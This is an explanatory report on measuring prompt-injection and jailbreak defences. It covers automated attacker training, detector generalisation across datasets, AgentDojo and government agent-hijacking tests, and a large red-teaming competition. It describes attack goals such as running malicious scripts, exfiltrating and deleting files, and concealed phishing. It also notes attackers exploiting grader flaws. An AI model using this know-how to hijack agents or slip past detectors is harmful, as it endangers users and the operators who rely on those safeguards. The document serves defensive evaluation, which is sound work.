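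Training against several defenders changes this by rewarding the attacker for learning more than one technique and identifying which defender it faces. Suppose technique A works 60% of the time on one defender and 5% on another, while technique B works 5% and 50% of the time. An attacker that always uses A succeeds 32.5% of the time on average, but one that picks the better technique for each defender succeeds 55% of the time.

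To check for this, Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, then tried the attacks it found for each one on the other eight. Successful attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its target. The test doesn't measure how many techniques the attacker can use against a single target. They judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by reading them, but labelling the attacks with a taxonomy and counting how many categories they cover would give a firmer answer.

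### Choices that people still make

People choose the scenarios, the places where GPT-Red can insert text, and the rules for success, and GPT-Red chooses the wording and technique. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6, the attacker controlled only one message, so the results don't cover injections split across several places. GPT-Red was also trained less on images, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. MIT Technology Review reports that it is weak at attacks that need a back-and-forth conversation, though human attackers would find these easy. People still find attacks that GPT-Red misses, and OpenAI sometimes gives it one of these and asks for variations.

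A badly written rule can also reward harmless attacks. In one training task, the defender's instructions banned Unicode symbols. An attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the grader counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities. OpenAI later improved the grading for its GPT-5.6 tests. An attacker that runs thousands of attempts will find flaws in the grader as well as in the defender, so someone has to read a sample of the successful attacks.

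### One generator for training and testing

GPT-5.6 was trained on attacks generated by GPT-Red, which also supplied many of the attacks used to test it. A low failure rate could therefore mean that GPT-5.6 resists injections in general or that it has learned the patterns in GPT-Red's attacks. CaptureGuard had the same advantage, since it was trained and tested on prompts generated by GPT-4o.

The order of training also favoured the defender. OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to train GPT-5.6, so GPT-Red could adjust its drafts during a test but had never trained against GPT-5.6. In the smaller experiment, later versions of the attacker were generally better at breaking every version of the defender, so a successor to GPT-Red would probably beat GPT-5.6 more often.

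For one test, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. This makes the test harder, but both halves come from the same generator and may contain variants of the same technique. They also kept one dataset from each domain, and the whole domain of agentic coding, out of training. Those tests measure whether resistance carries over to new tasks, but not to a different attacker. The replayed human attacks come from a separate source but can't adapt. Of the six direct-injection benchmarks in the paper, only Tensor Trust contains attacks by human players.

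Testing with a second generator would separate the two explanations. Suppose each generator succeeds 40% of the time against an older model that trained on neither generator's attacks. A new model trains on the first generator's attacks, and the success rate falls to 2% for the first generator and 20% for the second. A tester who used only the first generator would report a 95% reduction in successful attacks, but the reduction for the second is only 50%. The tester needs to run both generators on the older model because otherwise a low rate might just mean that the second generator is weak. The two generators should also start from different base models, since copies of one model may share blind spots.

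### Applying the method to a detector

GPT-Red attacks language models that carry out tasks rather than separate detectors, so its results are attack success rates, not miss rates. OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards that surround its models in live use, so it expects real attackers to succeed less often. The organisers of the public contest likewise asked companies to switch off their guardrails.

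The same loop could test a detector, and Wallace and colleagues cite *DuoGuard* (2025) as earlier work in which the defender was a classifier. However, the reward would need to change, because an attacker rewarded whenever the detector passed its text could succeed by writing harmless text. The text also has to work as an injection on an unprotected agent. A detector that retrains during the loop needs benign inputs as well.

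Several detectors, or several versions of one, would help keep the attacks varied. Replaying GPT-Red's existing attacks would take less work but would be an easier test for the detector, because GPT-Red generated them to persuade a model, not to look harmless to a classifier. A tester also has to decide how much the attacker can see. OpenAI sometimes showed GPT-Red the defender's full output and word probabilities, which outsiders rarely get. A detector's numerical score would show the attacker whether each revision moved closer to the threshold, while someone attacking a live service might learn only whether it had blocked the text.

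## How detectors score on attacks from outside their training data

A detector's score on public datasets may not carry over to attacks from another source, just as GPT-5.6's resistance to GPT-Red may not. Developers usually pool several datasets and split the pool at random, so the test attacks come from the same datasets as the training attacks. A tester can measure how much this inflates the score by keeping a whole dataset out of training and using it only for the test.

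### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested detectors on attacks from outside their training data, using 18 public datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them attacks. The attacks include jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a password and plainly harmful requests. The detectors are linear probes on a language model's activations, like the one in Anthropic's final system.

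In ordinary five-fold cross-validation, the tester shuffles all the samples, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, then repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every part contains samples from nearly every dataset. Leave-one-dataset-out testing divides the samples by source instead:

1. Set one dataset aside completely.
2. Train a detector on all the others.
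3. Run the detector on the dataset that was set aside and record its scores.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been set aside once.
5. Report the results for each dataset, then pool all the scores to calculate one overall figure.

Fomin merged one dataset of 114 samples into a larger one of the same kind, so the evaluation took 17 rounds. The overall figure is the AUC, or AUROC, which is the chance that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random benign prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

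| Model that supplies the activations | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, unseen datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

With Llama, the probe wrongly ranked about 4 in 1,000 pairs of attack and benign prompts in cross-validation and 88 in 1,000 on unseen datasets. Part of that rise may come from pooling the scores of 17 probes. Their scales may differ, and the pooled AUC compares an attack scored by one probe with a benign prompt scored by another.

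Results for single datasets avoid this problem, although they depend on a fixed threshold of 0.5. Six datasets have an official test split, so Fomin could compare accuracy with and without training samples from the same source. The two columns cover different samples from each dataset.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, same source in training | Accuracy, source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attacks only | 99.5% | 79.4% |
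| Enron | Benign emails only | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Jayavibhav | Mixed | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Mixed | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| SafeGuard | Mixed | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | Mixed | 80.2% | 77.7% |

For Mosscap, accuracy is the same as recall, so the detector's miss rate on password extraction rose from 0.5% to about 21%. For Enron, the false-positive rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, probably because two other datasets contain emails with injections. Without the Enron emails, most emails left in the training data are attacks, and a detector can learn to flag emails in general.

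### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only benign text. In cross-validation, any feature that identifies one of these eleven datasets also reveals the label. A detector could therefore score well without learning what an attack is. For example, it could learn that text formatted like an Enron email is benign and that text with Mosscap's system prompt is an attack.

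The datasets are easy to tell apart. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify the dataset a sample came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder and 89.1% of the time using raw activations, compared with about 6% for guessing. A sparse autoencoder splits a model's activations into many thousands of features, each of which ideally stands for one concept.

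To see whether the attack detector relies on such clues, Fomin checked how much weight each feature keeps when a dataset leaves the training data:

retention = lowest value, over all held-out datasets, of (weight without the dataset / weight with every dataset)

A feature that identifies attacks in general should have a retention near 1. Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By that rule, 14 of the 50 most important features (28%) were shortcuts with Llama, and 22 of 50 (44%) were with Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, and with Llama it ranges from 14% at 0.3 to 56% at 0.7.

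Some of the features counted as shortcuts may be legitimate. Six of them are linked to Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks. A feature that correctly recognises password extraction would therefore lose much of its weight when Mosscap is removed from the training data. The gap itself is also ambiguous, because holding out Mosscap removes both the dataset's quirks and the main examples of password extraction.

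Removing the 14 features with Llama only lowered average AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, apparently because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. The evidence shows that the detector can identify the source and that some of its weights depend on particular datasets, but it doesn't show how much of the gap this explains.

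Fomin also held out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on the three indirect injection datasets was 61.6% when all three were held out together and 62.3% when they were held out one at a time, so training on two of them barely helped with the third. Accuracy on harmful requests fell from 71.1% when the two datasets in that category were held out one at a time to 44.6% when both were held out together. It fell because the two datasets are very similar, so holding out only one leaves similar examples in the training data.

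### Seven remedies that failed

Fomin then tried seven ways to make the detector less dependent on its sources. The table shows how each changed accuracy on held-out datasets. The last row is for Gemma and the others are for Llama.

| Remedy | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Penalising the detector if a second classifier can identify the dataset | +0.4 |
| Deleting the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
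| Giving samples from small datasets more weight | −1.0 |
| A milder version of the same weighting | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing attacks and benign prompts | 0 to −0.1 |
| Removing the 22 shortcut features | +0.7 |

None came near to closing the gap, and the +0.4 was unstable from run to run. The most informative failure was deleting the 16 directions. Deleting the same number of random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the 16 must also have carried information about attacks. Deleting these 16 raised accuracy by 21.4 points on *LLMail-Inject* but lowered it by 34.4 on InjecAgent, a set of injections in the replies of an agent's tools. The features that distinguish the sources partly overlap with those that distinguish attacks from benign text, so a developer can't simply remove them.

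A high score on an unseen dataset can be misleading. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent's attacks without training on any of them, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none. InjecAgent contains only attacks, and the benchmark seems to have no harmless tool replies to compare them with. The Llama probe may flag everything in that unfamiliar format and the Qwen probe may pass everything, in which case neither figure is good evidence of how well the probes detect injections.

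### New prompts for ready-made detectors

Leave-one-dataset-out testing requires retraining, so only someone with the training data can do it. To test a detector that somebody else trained, a tester can write new prompts instead. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) gave ten public guardrail models 1,300 prompts from published datasets and 145 new ones. The new prompts mostly present a request as academic research, corporate security testing or a customer's plea for an exception.

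Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young concludes that Granite generalises best and might be the better choice where an operator expects new attacks.

Accuracy is a poor basis for that conclusion because about 38% of the public prompts are benign, compared with 7% of the new ones. The published totals allow a rough conversion to recall. The table gives ranges because the totals don't show how each model labelled the ten benign prompts in the new group.

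| Detector | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new | False-positive rate, all benign prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% | 9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% | 12% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% | 34% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% | 3% |

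Llama Guard's accuracy fell by 26 points, although its recall hardly changed. It passes nearly every prompt, so its accuracy depends on how many of the prompts are benign. Qwen3Guard, by contrast, lost a great deal of recall. The smaller Granite model kept its recall, but it caught only half of the attacks and flagged a third of the benign prompts. In 11% of cases it also answered the prompt instead of classifying it. A small drop is a good sign only if the detector also has high recall and few false alarms, because a detector that flagged prompts at random would show no drop at all.

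### Contamination, overfitting or harder prompts

Qwen3Guard may have scored lower on the new prompts because its training data contained the public ones, which is called contamination. Or it may have overfit to the typical style of public jailbreaks without seeing those exact prompts. The new prompts may also be harder or wrongly labelled. Young acknowledges that the test can't prove contamination.

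The prompts are suspect because Young wrote them in styles expected to succeed and because some labels are debatable. One published example asks which household chemicals people should never mix, and it belongs to a category where passing a prompt counts as a miss. Another asks for a late refund because of a death in the family. Young reports high agreement between the two annotators, but even if annotators agree that such a request is manipulative, many developers wouldn't want a safety classifier to block it. On the 28 prompts with a corporate framing, the ten models were wrong 96.8% of the time, and the best model caught a quarter of them. One developer's choice of training data is unlikely to explain why ten different models did so badly on the same prompts.

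Fomin's results suggest that overfitting matters too. The probe's training excluded the held-out dataset, and the attacks were of the same kind in both conditions, but accuracy still fell by up to 25 points. Qwen3Guard's recall fell by 54 to 62 points. The detectors are too different for an exact comparison, but the most likely explanation is that overfitting caused part of Qwen3Guard's drop and the choice of prompts caused much of the rest. Contamination may have contributed, but the large drop in each study can be explained without it.

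A tester could help separate the causes by writing a third group of prompts, made up of fresh attacks in the same styles as the public ones. If Qwen3Guard still caught about 90% of them, it would not have memorised the public prompts, and the 145 new prompts would be a different kind of test. If its recall fell sharply, memorisation would be more likely.

Young tested only open models available in 2025, because commercial models' terms of service restrict such attacks. Fomin's two probes on Qwen 3.5, a model family from February 2026, had the largest gaps. The ready-made detectors that Fomin ran on the same datasets are older, and nobody retrained them with a dataset held out. Their makers may have trained them on some of those datasets. Even so, ProtectAI's second classifier caught only 8% of the indirect injections, with a false-positive rate of 4.2%.

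In Fomin's paper, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3% of indirect injections at a 0.4% false-positive rate, while the Llama probe caught 20.5%. These figures contradict Fomin's summary, which says that the probes did better than Prompt Guard 2 at the same false-positive rate.

### Recall when false alarms have to be rare

The probe's weakness at 0.4% is typical of results outside the training data. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) measured recall on unseen datasets at fixed false-positive rates. They used public datasets because researchers who generate their own test prompts may build in their assumptions about how attackers write. Public datasets only partly avoid this problem, since GPT-4o-mini wrote the harmless sentences with suspicious words in NotInject, one of the benign sets they used.

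Several detectors were trained on only 694 prompts from three public datasets, then tested on held-out prompts from those datasets and on three outside collections. The table gives recall for a fine-tuned DeBERTa model, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, and LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner that uses ProtectAI's classifier.

| Test data | DeBERTa, 1% false positives | DeBERTa, 5% | Word frequencies, 5% | LLM Guard, 5% |
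|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same datasets as training | 74% | 94% | 62% | 27% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 34% | 52% | 28% | 21% |
| Injections and NotInject | 35% | 60% | 54% | 0.3% |
| Qualifire injections and benign prompts | 10% | 29% | 15% | 33% |

DeBERTa lost more than half of its recall on every outside collection at the stricter setting. The 74% is uncertain because that test had only 40 benign prompts. One false alarm would be a rate of 2.5%, so the 1% setting allows no false alarms. The results also depended on which prompts were used for training. Over three random splits, DeBERTa's 60% on NotInject and its accompanying attacks had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points.

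No detector was best on every test. LLM Guard did better than the others on Qualifire but caught one attack in 339 when the benign prompts came from NotInject. Adding hand-written flags for typical attack phrases to the word-frequency classifier slightly raised its recall on familiar data. But with NotInject as the benign set, the flags cut its recall at 5% false positives from 54% to 5%, because NotInject's harmless sentences contain the same phrases.

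Akinrele and Gowda attribute much of the weakness at low false-positive rates to poor calibration, meaning that the scores don't match real probabilities, and suggest rescaling them. Rescaling would help an operator choose a threshold, but it can't raise the figures in the table, because recall at a fixed false-positive rate depends only on how the prompts are ranked, and rescaling doesn't change the ranking. The researchers also set each threshold using the test data, which makes the detectors look better than they would with thresholds chosen beforehand.

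### A parallel from network security

Network attack detectors face the same problem, and experiments on them can be cleaner because their datasets label each family of attack. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tests four classifiers that classify records of network connections as benign or malicious. Zaro originally planned to use slightly altered versions of known attacks as a stand-in for new ones, but they proved unrealistic when he added held-out families as a check.

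XGBoost, a classifier built from many decision trees, caught 100.0% of new samples from known families at a false-positive rate of 1%. It caught 99.7% of known attacks after the strongest realistic alteration. When Zaro removed one family at a time from training, XGBoost caught an average of 40.2% of the missing family. The four classifiers' recall was 24 to 72 percentage points higher on altered attacks than on unseen families. Testing a prompt detector on synthetic variants can overstate its ability in the same way, because each variant stays close to the attack it came from.

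Results varied widely around the average, depending on the attack family. XGBoost caught every attack that floods a target from many machines, probably because floods from a single machine remained in its training data. It caught only 10% of port scans, in which an attacker looks for open entry points, even though its AUC on them was 0.949. The scans scored higher than most benign traffic but not higher than the top-scoring 1% of it, so an operator who allowed 1% false alarms would have missed nearly all of them. Fomin's AUC was 0.912, but recall at a strict threshold may have been equally poor.

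The size of the loss depends on the data. On a second network dataset, XGBoost caught 71.0% of unseen families. XGBoost learns from a table of numbers, whereas most prompt detectors start from a language model trained on a large amount of text, which may include information about techniques missing from the detector's own training data. The network results suggest that prompt detectors also do worse on unseen attacks, but they can't be used to predict how much worse.

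### The share of unseen attacks

The recall a detector achieves in service depends on how often it meets unfamiliar attacks. Let u be the share of attacks that come from families missing from its training data:

overall recall = (1 − u) × recall on known families + u × recall on unseen ones

Qwen3Guard's two accuracies are close to recall, so they can be used in place of it. If 20% of attacks come from unseen families (u = 20%), the estimated recall is 0.8 × 91.0% + 0.2 × 33.8% = 79.6%, and those families would account for about two thirds of the missed attacks.

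| u | Overall recall |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91.0% |
| 5% | 88.1% |
| 20% | 79.6% |
| 50% | 62.4% |

Young suggests that the smaller Granite model may suit services that face new attacks. With the same accuracies, the formula puts Granite ahead of Qwen3Guard only when u exceeds about 69%, and Granite would raise nearly four times as many false alarms.

A replay can't measure u, the share of attacks that are unfamiliar, because its log omits the unfamiliar attacks that nobody noticed. In a synthetic set, the tester chooses that share. New prompts make up 14% of the attacks in Young's test because Young wrote 135 of them. Writing 500 would have raised the share to 38% without any change in what attackers do.

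Random audits of live traffic can give a rough estimate of u for a past period, if the reviewers recognise the new attacks they read. That estimate may not hold for the next period, because attackers who find that a detector blocks the known techniques have a reason to try others. Improving recall on known families can therefore raise u. A careful report gives recall on known and new families separately, and shows overall recall for several values of u.

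### What a held-out family can stand in for

These tests cannot measure u, but a tester can estimate recall on unseen families by treating a known family as if it were new. The tester removes every example of that family from training, keeps everything else the same, and checks whether the detector catches it from its resemblance to the other families. This simulates the situation of a developer who has never collected that technique. Splitting the data by date similarly tests the detector on techniques that first appeared after the cutoff.

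Holding out a dataset changes the format, topics and benign text all at once, but it often leaves the attack technique in the training data because techniques such as role-play jailbreaks appear in several collections. To test a detector on new techniques, a tester has to label attacks by family and remove the tested family from every training dataset.

Even then, the simulation is incomplete. Testers can hold out only families that people have found and recorded, and attacks that went unnoticed may resemble the training data much less. Knowledge of the held-out family can also leak into the detector. Its underlying language model may have been trained on text about the technique, and the developers knew of the technique when they wrote the rules and chose the features and benign prompts. Closely related attacks may also stay in the training set, as they did with the flooding attacks. All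 of these make the held-out family easier to catch than a new one would be.

The held-out attacks are also static, whereas someone who invents a technique next month can adapt it to the live service.

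## Agent-hijacking tests before and after new attacks were written

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), measured how much test results change when attackers adapt to the target. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the best attack from a public test suite succeeded 11% of the time against one agent, while the best attack written for that agent succeeded 81% of the time. CAISI defines "agent hijacking" as an indirect prompt injection that makes an agent take harmful actions.

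### The AgentDojo test suite

The public suite was AgentDojo. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments with working tools and invented data. A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying a bill. An injection task is the attacker's goal, such as sending money to another account, and the injection sits in something the agent reads along the way. Each user task is paired with each injection task in the same environment:

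| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The 629 cases contain only 27 attacker goals. The suite has since grown to over 900 cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), so scores from different versions may not be comparable.

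After each run, a program inspects the environment to check whether the attack succeeded, for instance whether money was transferred. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language-model judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. A similar check shows whether the agent completed the user's task.

In another test, the agent included a detector, ProtectAI's classifier, which read the output of every tool call and stopped the agent if it found an injection. The attack success rate fell to 8%, but false alarms ended many legitimate tasks.

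### New attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet

CAISI's agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo at the time. It resisted the known attacks much better than its predecessor, so replaying them would have shown a clear improvement.

Red-teamers from CAISI and UK AISI then wrote attacks for this particular model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the Workspace user tasks and measured success on the rest, so the 81% success rate doesn't come from fitting attacks to the test tasks. The attacks also worked in the other three environments, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know exactly where the agent will run.

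CAISI held out user tasks but doesn't mention holding out the attacker's goals. Letting red-teamers know the goals in advance is reasonable, since real attackers know what they want. Reporting only the strongest attack may raise the 81% a little, but the 11% is also the result for the strongest attack. Neither point could explain a gap of 70 percentage points.

Both figures are attack success rates for a whole agent, not miss rates for a detector, so we can't tell from them how many of the new attacks a classifier in front of the agent would have flagged.

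### Five goals and 25 attempts

CAISI also looked at five attacker goals separately:

- sending a harmless email to a stranger
- downloading and running a malicious script
- sending a login code to a stranger
- sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user is meeting that day
- emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom

The average success rate was 57%, but the rates for individual goals differed widely. The malicious script often worked, and it is among the most dangerous attacks because it can enable others. A developer could lower the average over the five goals by ten percentage points just by cutting the success rate of the harmless email from 100% to 50%, but the script would be as dangerous as before.

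An agent may respond differently to the same text on another run, so CAISI repeated each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, so about half the attacks that would fail on one attempt succeeded on another.

If every attack had a 57% chance of working on each attempt, practically all of them would have worked within 25 attempts. The 20% that never worked must have had much lower chances. An attack with an 11% chance per attempt has only about a 5% chance of failing 25 times in a row.

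Repeated attempts also matter for detectors, because a classifier that always gives the same text the same score will miss every copy of an attack it misses once. All 25 attempts then reach the model behind it.

### A competition against 13 models

A later red-teaming competition used many more human attackers. The security company Gray Swan published the results in March 2026, and OpenAI later copied the competition's scenarios to test GPT-Red. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports over 250,000 attempts and at least one success against each of the 13 models.

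Participants in the three-week competition, which offered $40,000 in prizes, found 8,648 successful attacks. Dziemian (2026) notes in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that new successes kept coming at a roughly constant rate. A longer competition would therefore have produced more.

Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates average over every attempt, including people's early failures, so they can't be compared directly with CAISI's 81%, which is for the best finished attack.

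Most attacks in the competition also had to stay hidden from the user, which lowered the success rates further. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply met the other conditions in 53% of those cases, giving the 8.5% success rate. Claude Opus 4.5's reply met them in only about 24% of the cases where it took the harmful action, which implies it took that action in about 2% of attempts. By AgentDojo's definition, which ignores concealment, Gemini would have failed about eight times as often as Claude, instead of 17 times.

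### Replaying 2,679 successful attacks

The organisers then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. They ran each attack once against all 13 models and two other models, but skipped scenarios with images for models that can't read images. The table groups the attacks by the model they originally succeeded against.

| Model originally broken | Attacks | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
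|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | See the retests below | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks that had broken the most resistant model worked on all the others, while attacks that had broken vulnerable models rarely worked on resistant ones. The organisers suggest that only attacks that exploit a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions get past strong safety training, whereas simpler tricks are enough for a vulnerable model.

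The direction is clear, but the percentages for Claude Opus 4.5 come from at most 44 attacks. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 12 to 15 percentage points even if the attacks are independent, and many attacks in the competition were not. One participant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks across 21 scenarios and nine models.

An attack recorded on one model may also fail on another just because it addresses the model by the wrong name. When Debenedetti and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an injection addressed to "the model" succeeded 45.8% of the time, while the same injection addressed to Claude succeeded 23.7%. A tester can correct the name, but the test is then no longer an exact replay.

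The mix of sources strongly affects the overall score. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest overall attack success rate of any model, at 2.5%. A model that gave way to all 44 attacks from Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest in the set, but resisted all the others would have had a rate of only 1.6%. Reporting the success rate separately for each source would reveal this weakness.

The models that took part in the competition are also at a disadvantage against newer ones, because the set includes attacks chosen because they had worked on those models. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. About 13% of the attacks in the set had originally worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even if all of those worked again, the success rate of the rest against it would be about 37%, so most of the improvement is real.

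The source of the attacks matters just as much for a team with its own log. Attacks recorded on a weak model may all fail on a stronger one, as AgentDojo's standard attack did in the Ajar tests. The competition ran without guardrails, so its results don't show which attacks a detector would have caught.

### When a recorded success does not repeat

The replay included each attack's original target, and Dziemian describes the results on those targets as retest rates. Attacks on the Claude and GPT models worked again at least half of the time, but many failed on the model they had broken before, so a recorded success does not mean that an attack will work every time.

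Some of this variation may come from the judge. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action, but a language model judged whether the reply hid it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) notes that such a judge can give different verdicts on the same response. It proposes counting a jailbreak only if several independent verdicts all agree that the response is harmful. This excludes responses that were called harmful by chance, but it also discards some real successes. If a judge recognises a harmful response 90% of the time, five independent verdicts will all be correct only 59% of the time.

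The judging criteria can matter even more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the check only looked for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model evaluated the answers and 42% when the researchers read them informally.

Selection makes the problem worse, because an attack is logged only if it works. Suppose people try 1,000 attacks once each, and each has a 10% chance of working. About 100 succeed and are logged. If the tester replays those 100 against the unchanged model, about ten will succeed. Anyone who compared this with the 100 logged successes would conclude that the model had become 90% safer.

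The correct baseline is the old version's retest rate. If logged attacks work again 60% of the time on the old version and 45% of the time on the new one, the success rate has fallen by a quarter. Comparing the 45% with the log, where every attack succeeded, would suggest that it had fallen by more than half.

One replay per attack is also too few to show that a particular attack no longer works. An attack that succeeds 60% of the time fails 40% of the time. If the runs are independent, the chance that it fails three in a row is:

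0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

A tester who replayed 100 such attacks once each would see about 40 failures, and could mistake every one for a fix. With three replays each, about six attacks would still look fixed. Weaker attacks need many more runs:

| Chance of success per run | Fails one replay | Fails three | Fails ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.4% | 0.01% |
| 20% | 80% | 51% | 11% |
| 5% | 95% | 86% | 60% |

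Replaying each attack once can still give an accurate average success rate. With 1,000 independent attacks that each succeed 60% of the time, the measured average would usually be within three percentage points of 60%. The organisers ran each attack only once because more runs were impractical at that scale, so their overall rates are more reliable than the result for any one attack.

These extra runs are unnecessary for a classifier whose scores don't vary.

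### What fixed attack sets are still good for

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to defeat twelve published defences, several of which had been tested on fixed attack sets. A low attack success rate on a fixed set is therefore weak evidence that a defence will hold against an attacker who studies it.

Fixed sets are still useful for comparing systems, because every system faces the same attacks. In the competition, people chose which models to attack and how long to keep trying, and the replay removed those differences in effort. Fixed sets also work for regression checks after an update, because old attacks are good enough for that purpose.

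Replaying a fixed set of attacks also takes less effort than finding new ones. Replaying the competition's attacks took about 40,000 automated runs, whereas finding them took 464 people three weeks. Adaptive attacks are also hard to repeat. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that most researchers don't release their attack programs because they are concerned about misuse. Other researchers can't run an unreleased program against a new model, but anyone with a fixed set of attacks can replay them.

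A fixed set of attacks stops being useful for comparing systems once they all pass. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind say fixed attacks no longer worked on the leading models by mid-2025. By autumn 2026, replayed attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The researchers still found new attacks that worked on models with rates this low.

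*AutoDojo* (2026) shows the same difference with a detector in place. AgentDojo's fixed attack succeeded less than 10% of the time against DeepSeek-v4-Pro without a defence, and never when the detector PIGuard was used. Newly generated attacks succeeded 8.2% of the time against the model with PIGuard, more often than the fixed attack had without it. PIGuard also reduced the share of user tasks that the agent completed from 89.5% to 54.4%.

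An attack success rate of zero can also mean that the agent did very little. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), no AgentDojo attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 with its default instructions. The researchers read the records and found that the agent had often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. They then told it to act without asking for clarification, so that the test would measure resistance to injections instead of hesitation.

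### Renewing the attacks

Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add tasks and attacks. CAISI fixed bugs in the existing cases and added new attack goals, including running a program from an unknown address, stealing user data in bulk and automating phishing. It often got the agent to pursue these goals, and published its additions for other testers.

Competitions bring in attacks that a small team might not think of. Gray Swan (2025) ran a larger competition with UK AISI before the 2026 one, and people made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded 62,000 times. After the 2026 competition, the company announced that it planned quarterly updates with new scenarios and models. Automated attackers such as GPT-Red can supply more attacks between competitions.

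The organisers gave UK AISI and CAISI the full 2026 dataset. They gave each AI developer the attacks on its own models and on open models, to train its defences, but held back the rest so that developers couldn't train on it before future tests.

Gray Swan publicly released a much easier set of 95 attacks, which had broken Qwen3 VL 235B but none of the closed models in the replay. This makes the attacks safer to publish. Outside testers can use them to check that the test software works, but not to rank the closed models, which have already resisted all of them.

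Updating the attack set makes scores harder to compare over time. Suppose 3% of last year's attacks succeeded against an old model, and 4% of this year's attacks succeed against a new one. The new model may still be more resistant, because this year's attacks may be stronger. If 9% of this year's attacks succeed against the old model, the new model is much better at resisting them. Organisers therefore need to keep testing some older models on each new set for as long as those models remain available.
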